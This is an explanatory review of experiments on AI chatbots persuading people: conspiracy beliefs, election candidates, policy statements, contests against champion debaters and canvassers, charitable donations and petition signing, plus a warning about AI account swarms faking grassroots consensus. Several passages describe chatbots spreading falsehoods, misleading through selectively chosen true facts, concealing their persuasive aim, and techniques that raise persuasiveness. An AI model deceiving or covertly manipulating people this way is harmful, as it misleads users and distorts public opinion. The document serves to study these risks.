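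Suppose a user asks a chatbot to stage a debate about rent control between a tenant, a landlord and an economist, and after a few rounds all three endorse a modest cap with exemptions for new buildings. Their agreement is weak evidence about rent control, because simulated speakers tend to converge whatever the merits of the question. It is even weaker evidence about real tenants and landlords, who would probably not have changed their minds. One model generated all the arguments and concessions, so the economist's support is not independent of the other speakers'.

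The debate may still be useful as a list of arguments to check. Asking for the best case for each side in separate conversations should work better, since no speaker can then shift towards another's position, though none of these studies tested this. Using chatbots from different companies makes the answers somewhat more independent, but less than a user might expect. When Proma and colleagues asked models from several developers which participants they would follow, their choices were highly correlated. Most of the models in these experiments were small or are no longer current, so the size of the effects may differ in newer ones.

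### The warning about invented crowds

Participants in Song's experiment knew they were talking to AI, which gave them a reason to discount the agents' agreement. People would lack that reason if a crowd of AI accounts were disguised. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, warns that language models could soon run such crowds. It defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that coordinate with little human direction, infiltrate communities and adapt to how people there behave. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, quoted in Newton's *Malicious AI swarms could hijack democracy and may even go unnoticed*, expect swarms to plant stories in separate communities and amplify them until they look like grassroots agreement, which they call "synthetic consensus". *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, an essay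 by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, who also co-wrote the *Science* article, contrasts these swarms with older networks of bots, which it describes as simple-minded.

The article presents an argument rather than an experiment, so it doesn't estimate how many swarms exist or how many people's minds they have changed. Schroeder and colleagues say the eventual impact is not fixed. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, still called swarms a "plausible near-future escalation".

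The argument is strongest on independence. A reader who mistakes five accounts for five neighbours will reason as in the first row of the probability table, when the second row applies. The reader may then feel both kinds of influence, whereas Song's participants reported mainly the normative kind. It is therefore reasonable to expect a disguised group to have a larger effect than an open one, but neither group experiment tested this. Chen and colleagues write that their results quantify the conditions under which a swarm could steer a group. That claim is too strong, because the agents in their game had no message to spread and were describing a figure for points. A swarm would also have to stay hidden, which many of the Zurich team's accounts failed to do.

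## Chatbots told to argue for a candidate or a policy

In most experiments on political persuasion, a single chatbot argues for the side the researchers chose, without inventing a biography or claiming to belong to a party. These experiments have involved far more people than the research on personas. They show how much a model can change opinions with arguments and an ordinary assistant's manner, which provides a baseline for testing whether a persona makes it more persuasive.

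### Conspiracy theories, argued from both sides

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that people believed a conspiracy theory less after discussing it with GPT-4, which argued against it. People who talked with the model about an unrelated subject hardly changed their minds, so answering the same question twice did not cause the drop. The result was encouraging because conspiracy beliefs are reputed to withstand any evidence. But the model was mostly arguing for the truth, and the experiment could not show whether it would have been less persuasive arguing for conspiracy theories.

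*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each person then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. Automated fact-checks classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

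| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change in belief after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without an instruction to be accurate, these models raised belief in the theories about as much as they lowered it. Participants in the first experiment rated the arguments for them slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5).

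The truth did have an advantage in two other ways. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion willing to post in the theory's favour fell by 24 percentage points after a chatbot argued against it. When a chatbot argued for it, the proportion rose by 9 points at most, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Nobody published these posts, but people do seem more careful about what they repeat than about what they come to believe.

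Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the increase in belief by about two-thirds but barely changed how much the model could reduce belief. Part of the cut came from the 15% of these conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because the accurate facts it presented led it to argue against the theory instead. In the rest, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations in the first two experiments, a chatbot arguing for a theory raised belief by about 11 points, so checking each claim separately would not catch all of the deception. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories whichever side the researchers assigned it, and belief fell by 14 points among people who were supposed to hear the case in favour.

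After the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory learned that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the experiment. Because the correction came immediately, the experiment cannot show how long the false belief would have lasted or whether a correction would work weeks later.

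These figures are changes from before to after a conversation, with no untreated control group. The comparison between the two sides is still sound because people were randomly assigned to them. In the first experiment, the two groups ended up about 26 points apart. But everyone had chosen a theory they were unsure about, and committed believers or sceptics might have moved much less.

### Three elections

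In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. They ran the experiment in the United States before the presidential election of 2024, and in Canada and Poland before those countries' national elections of 2025. The samples were more than 2,000 Americans, about 1,500 Canadians and about 2,100 Poles, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Participants rated their preference between the two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, and said how likely they were to vote and for whom. They knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

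David Rand, a senior author on the paper, told Scientific American that the American chatbots moved people's preferences by "a couple of percentage points" on that scale. He called this "not a huge effect" but considerably more than he would expect from a campaign advertisement. According to the published peer review of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, about a third of the effect reported in an early draft remained more than a month later. One referee doubted whether a shift from 100 to 98 on the scale means much.

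The answers about voting are easier to interpret. The table compares people who talked to a chatbot arguing for one candidate with people who talked to a chatbot arguing for the opponent.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in share intending to vote for the candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
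| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Both groups heard a one-sided case, so each difference combines one chatbot's effect in favour of the candidate with the other's effect against. The effect of a chatbot compared with no conversation would be smaller. For example, the share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after people talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after people talked with the pro-Trump one.

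The effects may have been smaller in the United States because nearly everyone already had a firm view of Trump. Scientific American reports that opinions shifted most in another experiment, in which 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Many voters probably had no settled opinion on that subject. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

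The American chatbots also made their own candidate's supporters more likely to vote. Among supporters who had not already said they were certain to vote, the stated likelihood was 5.2 points higher for Harris voters and 4.0 points higher for Trump voters than among similar people who heard the other side. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found no such effect overall. Hesitant supporters there said they were more likely to vote after talking with their own side's chatbot, but part of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because people who give an unusually low answer once tend to give a higher one the next time. People who answer 100 can only stay there or go down.

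Some of the Canadian and Polish chatbots were told to avoid facts and evidence. Scientific American reported that these were less persuasive, but participants' answers about voting show this clearly only for the chatbot that argued for Poilievre. Its effect on the vote fell by 6.9 percentage points, to about 2.9, when it could not use facts. For Carney and both Polish candidates, Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between chatbots with and without facts, though the groups may have been too small to reveal a moderate one.

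### Size, training, instructions and personal details

Lin and colleagues showed that chatbots could persuade voters. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), reports a larger project to find out what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. The team ran three experiments in Britain with 19 models and 707 political statements. They recruited 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once, making 76,977 participants when each repeat is counted. Hackenburg had earlier led the test of GPT-4's partisan roles.

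Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot that tried to change their view in a set direction, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, so the figures measure the effect of the persuasion itself. The first column of numbers in this table gives the effect before each change.

| Change | Effect before (points) | Added effect (points) |
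|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Ten times as much computing in pre-training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising reply, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most promising reply, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
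| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The second row is an estimate from a line fitted across models of different sizes. To separate the effect of size from that of post-training, the team gave a range of open models the same training in ordinary conversation. Among these, each tenfold increase in computing added 1.8 points. Among commercial models, which developers had trained in different, undisclosed ways, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, although both were probably much larger.

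The team also tried two kinds of post-training to make models more persuasive. In one, they fine-tuned open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this made no significant difference. The Zurich team's attempt to train a model on comments that had won deltas was also disappointing, so training models to imitate successful persuasion may not work well. The other method used a reward model, a second model trained to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At every turn, the software generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made a small Llama model, which could run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The commercial models gained less, perhaps because their replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

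Personalisation was the least effective change. The researchers tried putting a person's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt, training models on conversations that included details such as age, party and ideology, and giving these details to the reward model. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. In the Polish election experiment, too, withholding personal information from the chatbot did not significantly change its effect on people's votes.

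Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found little benefit from tailoring. In two experiments with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on how schools should handle controversial subjects. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one based on their traits and beliefs. The rest had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for changing.

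Most versions moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on the generic message. The experiments could only detect differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they would have missed an effect as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found for personalisation. Both sets of results are therefore consistent with personalisation helping a little, but much less than public concern about microtargeting would suggest. A campaign that reached millions of people could still want an extra half point. None of these methods used the years of private detail that a personal assistant might collect.

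The results on conversation are harder to reconcile. A conversation added 2.9 points over a short message with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5. Argyle and colleagues should have been able to detect gaps of that size, but their conversations lasted a few minutes at most and, by their own analysis, contained much the same core arguments as the messages. The nine-minute conversations in Britain had room for far more material than 200 words. Conversation may therefore persuade mainly because it lets a chatbot say more. The weak results for motivational interviewing, which supplied no new arguments and had no significant effect on immigration opinions, fit this explanation.

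Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most effective models, instructions and training could let a chatbot move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About a month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's ordinary effect remained. However, survey participants have a reason to give a chatbot nine minutes of attention, so these results don't show whether voters would have such conversations in ordinary life.

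### Whether facts cause the persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues think that most of these improvements work by getting more information into the conversation. They measured information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. "The Netherlands has more bicycles than people" would count as one, but "We owe it to our children to act" would not. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 such claims from about 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

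The team randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, to present facts and evidence, or to be as persuasive as possible. Across the instructions, the average number of claims had a correlation of 0.77 with the average opinion afterwards, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The instruction to present facts produced the most claims and was the most persuasive.

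This is better evidence than a comparison of individual conversations, whose content depends partly on the participant. But the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction can change many things at once:

difference between two instructions = (extra claims × effect of one claim) + effect of everything else that changed

Suppose that telling a chatbot to use facts adds eight claims to its replies and moves users' opinions 2.4 points further. If nothing else changed, each claim accounts for 0.3 points. But the instruction may also make the replies longer and more confident. If that alone adds 1.6 points, the eight claims account for only 0.8 points, or 0.1 each. Both explanations predict the same averages, so adding participants would not help to decide between them.

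The correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99, because each part of the research compared only eight instructions. Across all their conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, and 75% among the commercial models. These figures have the same problem, since whatever made some models supply more facts may also have made them clearer or more authoritative.

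Forbidding a chatbot to use facts, as Lin and colleagues did, is a more direct test. But Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that this may make the chatbot worse in general. For example, if someone asks what Poilievre would do about housing, a chatbot that can't use facts will sound evasive.

Chen, Kalla and Le tested the instruction that had worked best in Britain on seven newer models with 19,145 Americans. The chatbots argued about a $15 minimum wage or about lower state college fees for immigrants without legal status. Half were given the facts instruction, and half were told only to persuade. The researchers compared the share of people on the chatbot's side afterwards with the share in a group that had no political conversation.

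| Model | Effect with plain instruction (percentage points) | Effect with facts instruction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Second experiment | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

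Overall, the facts instruction made no detectable difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that it helped Claude and Grok and hurt OpenAI's models. The evidence is stronger for the drop in OpenAI's models, which was large in both experiments. The gains for Claude and Grok in the first experiment were under one point and could easily be due to chance. In Britain, some earlier OpenAI models had gained the most from the same instruction, so its effect seems to depend on the model version, not just the company.

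GPT-5 lost nearly half its persuasive effect when told to rely on facts, even though its conversations then contained more explicit sources and numbers, according to ratings by another language model. Across 4,790 conversations, those ratings were unrelated to how far people's opinions moved. The ratings measured how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims a chatbot made, so they do not directly contradict the British result. The most reasonable conclusion is that facts often help, but an instruction to supply them can also remove other things that persuade people.

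In the same analysis, people's opinions changed most in conversations where the chatbot urged them to act, for example by signing a petition. Urging action might be an effective technique, but a chatbot might also suggest a petition only after someone has started to agree, so a correlation of this kind can easily mislead.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search rate each of the chatbots' claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The team counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% did. But several of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

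| Change | Share of accurate claims before | Share of accurate claims after |
|---|---|---|
| Facts instruction, March 2025 version of GPT-4o | 78% | 62% |
| Facts instruction, GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| Facts instruction, GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than its predecessor but about 12.5 percentage points less accurate. The reward model reduced accuracy in the open models by 2.2 percentage points. In the most persuasive combinations, chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of which were inaccurate. Newer models were not always more accurate. GPT-4.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5's.

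Falsehoods may have made the chatbots more persuasive, or may have been a side effect of producing so many claims. Rand, who worked on both this project and the election experiments, favours the second explanation. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," he says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. He told Scientific American that a model that has run out of accurate evidence starts "grasping at straws". Across the British experiments, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the team controlled for the total number of claims.

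They also told one Llama model to make up information, and it did not become more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The conspiracy experiments suggest that false claims help a chatbot more when it is arguing for something untrue. Requiring GPT-4o to be accurate made it only slightly less persuasive when it argued against conspiracy theories, but much less persuasive when it argued for them. A chatbot arguing for a political position with plenty of real evidence behind it may therefore lose little persuasiveness if it has to be accurate.

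More persuasion doesn't always require less accuracy. The open models trained on persuasive conversations became 4.9 percentage points more accurate without becoming less persuasive. The trade-off appeared when researchers tried to maximize persuasion or the number of facts without also rewarding accuracy.

In the election experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents. Scientific American reports that this held in all three countries and across different models. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai write that AI persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'", even when a model is told to be truthful. The models may have had less accurate material to draw on for right-leaning candidates, or may have learned arguments from those candidates' supporters that contained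 more errors. The difference in accuracy alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### Differences between companies' models

In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, in August 2025, the chatbots raised support for lower college fees by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a person made the case. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. A technical fault had left the minimum wage video blank, so the researchers used an earlier experiment to estimate the effect of an advertisement, at about 5.9 points.

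These numbers look larger than the British ones partly because the outcome is different. Anyone who moved from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree" counts as a new supporter, even if a 100-point scale would show only a modest change. People also had more exposure to the chatbots than to the advertisements, since a chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns. The comparison shows that a conversation can persuade people more than a short advertisement can, but a skilled person in a live discussion would be much harder to beat. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, so they could not tell whether either advantage lasted.

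Claude was the most persuasive model overall in both experiments and Grok was the least, with the OpenAI and Google models in between. On the minimum wage in the second experiment, the effects ranged from 10.7 points for Grok 4 to 16.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but the differences between models next to each other in the ranking could be. The ranking applies only to the versions tested, all of which their developers have since replaced.

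All four models in the second experiment were more persuasive when they argued for the policies than when they argued against them. This is poor evidence that chatbots are better at arguing for left-wing positions, because opponents of the policies may have been easier to persuade than supporters. The researchers always assigned a chatbot to argue against the participant's existing opinion, so opponents of a higher minimum wage heard the case for it and supporters heard the case against it.

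### What is left for persona and style

A generic 200-word message from GPT-4o moved British opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with a model told only to be persuasive moved them by 8.3. Neither used a persona, so a model doesn't need one to have an effect of this size. The experiments can't show how much a persona would add, because nearly all participants encountered the same kind of speaker, an AI assistant making a case.

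Style made some difference. The second-best of the eight instructions added 1.4 points to the effect of the plain one, while the instructions to appeal to moral values and to use deep canvassing reduced the effect. In deep canvassing, a method from door-to-door campaigns, the persuader first spends time listening to the other person. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that such methods may work less well for an AI than for a human, for example if people think an AI has less empathy.

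The same caution applies to the storytelling instruction, which told chatbots to share personal experiences. Readers who know that the speaker is software have good reason to discount these experiences. The success of facts over stories in these experiments is therefore weak evidence about the invented people in the Zurich experiment, such as a Reddit user who claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, because readers there believed that the experiences were real.

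Style could explain more of the effect of post-training. Post-training made a newer version of GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one of about the same size, and it also shapes the assistant character, including its warmth and confidence. The newer version made more than 25 claims in a conversation when told to use facts, so the number of claims may explain much of the difference. But OpenAI did not say what it had changed, and outsiders cannot separate the effect of the newer version's manner from that of its facts. In the American comparison, people changed their views less when a chatbot often rebutted or challenged them. This might be an effect of the chatbot's manner, or it might mean that stubborn people attract more rebuttals.

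None of the large experiments on candidates and policies gave several chatbots the same claims and varied only who seemed to be speaking or how they spoke. Song and colleagues came closer by scripting the arguments in advance, but they varied the number of speakers, not their identity.

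## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots against champion debaters and professional canvassers in live, typed conversations. These are meant to be harder opponents than a campaign video. The first version of the report appeared in June 2026 and a revised version in November.

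### The persuaders and their conversations

The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They recruited 6,923 people in Britain through Prolific, a company that finds paid research participants. These participants held 18,978 conversations. The 295 human persuaders included members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and debaters from world championships. The third experiment used 19 canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each over their careers.

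Experts could choose their issues, research them beforehand and win cash bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance. Each debater had about five practice conversations with real participants but did not learn how persuasive the debater had been.

In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued that the UK should do one of ten things: return historic objects such as the Parthenon Marbles, abolish the two-child benefit cap, allow more immigrants, keep the monarchy, legalise physician-assisted suicide, ban social media for under-16s, back a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory, impose harsher punishments on peaceful protesters who block roads or railways, protect controversial speech at universities, or raise the state pension age. Each position statement also included a drawback. The one on the monarchy, for example, mentioned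 the expense to taxpayers and the unelected head of state.

As each participant arrived, software randomly assigned them to a human persuader, a persuasive chatbot or a control conversation, in which a chatbot discussed a neutral, non-political subject. The human persuaders waited online so they could be matched live. Participants did not learn whether their partner was a person. The two sides took turns writing, and the participant could stop after the second turn. The persuasive conversations about policy had a median length of 6 turns and 14 minutes.

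Participants rated their support on three 0–100 scales before and after, and the team averaged the three. They then fitted this model, in which each term on the right is an estimated contribution to a person's final opinion:

opinion after = opinion before + issue + type of partner + number of earlier conversations + individual persuader + individual participant + unexplained variation

The term for the type of partner estimates the persuasive effect. The term for the individual persuader matters because there were only 19 canvassers. If one of them was exceptionally good, that person's many conversations would be weak evidence about canvassers in general, so the statistical model widens the margin of error to allow for this.

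### Results on opinions and donations

The chatbots were more persuasive than the members of the public, the tournament winners, the debaters and the canvassers. The canvassers were persuasive themselves, moving opinions 6.9 points further than the control conversation did (95% interval 5.4 to 8.5). The chatbots moved opinions 5.9 points further than the canvassers did (4.3 to 7.5), which made their total effect nearly twice as large.

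The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. The team recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They competed against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. After a conversation (median 5 turns and 10 minutes), participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

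In the November version, people who talked with the AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than people who talked with a canvasser (11.3 to 18.1), or about 15 pence more per person. In the June version, the gap was 10.8 points (6.4 to 15.1). Both intervals are well above zero, so the AI's advantage is clear, but its size is less certain.

The November summary also describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. This ratio is much less certain than the gap, because it is calculated by dividing by the canvassers' effect, which is itself uncertain. In the June figures, the canvassers raised donations by 6.4 points over the control conversation, with an interval from 0 to 12.8, so the ratio could take a very wide range of values.

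In September 2026, the team invited everyone back. A median of 10 months had passed since the first two experiments, and about 5 months since the other two. The effects on opinion had shrunk substantially for both human and AI persuaders. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and the team could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

### Coaching the debaters and limiting the AI

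The second experiment tested two explanations for the AI's advantage. One was that the debaters lacked feedback and didn't know what they were competing against. The team gave them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at important moments in their conversations. The AI still won, so unfamiliarity with the task or with the AI's arguments can't be the whole explanation, though a debater who had seen the AI's reply would still have needed time to type it.

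The other explanation was that the AI simply wrote more, and faster. The team limited some chatbots to the pace of the debaters in the first experiment, with targets of 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply. The models did not keep reliably to a word limit, so the researchers set a new target each day:

next target = (debaters' average − share of conversations completed × AI's average so far) / (1 − share of conversations completed)

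Suppose 40% of the conversations are complete and the AI has averaged 60 words per message. The next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. If the AI's remaining messages average 45 words, its overall average will be 51.

Under these limits, the coached debaters tied with the AI. This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came mostly from writing more and faster, and that at equal length its messages were about as persuasive as a champion debater's. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, which fits the earlier evidence on factual claims. But the limits changed length, speed and content together, so we can't tell from this test which mattered most.

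The limits also led participants to rate the AI's arguments and how much they had learned from it about 12 points lower. They rated it 7.5 points more human-like, but this did not make up for the AI saying less.

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment's rules may have contributed to the humans' slowness. The software blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and it prevented human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A professional who answers the same objection every day would normally have a prepared answer to paste.

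### Typed conversations with paid strangers

Typing puts canvassers at a disadvantage against a language model. In person, they can use tone of voice, notice a frown and build rapport, but these skills help little in a text chat. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent research that found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages, and no gain from adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations. These findings make it less likely that speech alone would reverse the result, but nobody in these experiments met face to face.

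The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants. The AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the listener already trusts, such as a friend who asks them to vote or give money. The donation was small and came out of money that participants had just received. People might respond differently if asked for a monthly payment from their own bank account.

The participants earned about £12 an hour for their attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods. The saving is modest, given how little it costs to generate a chatbot's text, because a campaign still has to pay to find an audience.

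### Why earlier studies found a draw

Before these experiments, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. It converted each comparison to Hedges' g, which is the AI's effect minus the humans' effect in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A positive g means the AI was more persuasive. The meta-analysis then averaged the results, weighting each by 1 / (its sampling variance + the variance between studies). Large studies count for more, but the second term stops one very large study from dominating the average. The average g was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. By comparison, if opinions in the canvasser experiment had a standard deviation of 25 points, the AI's lead of 5.9 points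 would be a g of about 0.24.

The average conceals a lot of disagreement. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that 76% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies, with chance accounting for the rest. The 12 comparisons in the seven studies varied in model, format and topic:

| Model | Comparisons | Format of the AI's case | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 5 | Single message under 200 words | Policy, vaccination, propaganda |
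| GPT-4 | 2 | Single message of 200–500 words | Health |
| GPT-4 | 2 | Conversation | Politics |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 | 3 | Conversation | Politics, a quiz |

All the oldest models wrote short messages and all the Claude models held conversations, so it is hard to separate the effects of model and format. None of the three factors made a significant difference when analysed separately. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed them together, conversation had a large advantage of 0.49 over single messages. But this analysis estimated six numbers from only 12 results, and it also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is implausible enough to cast doubt on its other results. The researchers warn that the analysis may fit chance patterns in the data.

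Limits on the AI's writing provide better evidence about format. If the AI beats experts because it writes more in the same time, it should lose that advantage when both sides produce one message of similar length and the human has plenty of time to write it. Most of the earlier comparisons used this format, as did the contest in which GPT-4 roughly matched Democratic consultants on left-wing messages.

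Newer models probably account for some of the difference too. The most recent models in the meta-analysis date from early 2025. Two of its 12 comparisons came from an earlier experiment by Chen, Kalla and others, which found no significant difference between conversations with a Claude model and campaign advertisements. When Chen and colleagues used newer models in a very similar setting, the chatbots clearly beat the advertisements. The newer models are the most likely cause because the format stayed the same, although the participants in the two experiments differed somewhat.

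Topic is the weakest explanation for the AI's larger lead. In the combined analysis, AI did worse against humans on politics than on health. If that pattern held, the AI's lead in arguments about immigration and the monarchy should have been smaller than in the earlier studies, but it was larger.

The average also depends heavily on which studies are included. Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, had a system of AI agents repeat the analysis from a one-sentence question. It got a g of 0.143 (0.059 to 0.226) from eight studies, five of which were also in the original analysis. The question allowed comparisons with any message not written by a language model, and the system wrongly included a study that measured which messages people preferred. Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two estimates similar because they differ by less than 0.20. That tolerance is generous,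 since the original analysis found no clear difference in persuasiveness and the repeat found AI more persuasive.

### Getting people to act

People can agree with a cause and still do nothing for it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people in Britain, that measured what people did after talking with a chatbot. The researchers assigned each participant a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the treatment of mother pigs, and the charity or campaign group behind it. The chatbot tried to persuade them to sign and had instructions not to reveal that aim. A control group talked with a chatbot about a neutral subject. The conversations averaged about seven minutes.

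To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive updates from the organisation. In the first experiment, they also received a bonus they could donate. They could raise more money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3 pence a click, and could later redirect the money to another charity. In the second experiment, they chose where to send 25 pence.

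| Action | Effect, first experiment | Effect, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Sent charity money to the petition's organisation | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points | Not measured |
| Clicks to raise money | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The effect on clicking was no longer significant when a single petition, about child poverty, was excluded. The effects on signing were large, but the control group's conversation was unrelated to the petition. Part of the increase may therefore have come from spending seven minutes on the cause or from being asked directly, and a leaflet or a volunteer might have achieved some of it. The experiments did not compare the AI with human persuaders.

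The researchers then looked at whether the chatbots that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was only 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

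Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that experiments on attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. The correlations are weak support for such a broad conclusion. With 15 data points, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight the range is wider still. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which left little variation for attitudes to predict. And the correlations compare versions of a chatbot, so they don't show whether the individuals who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

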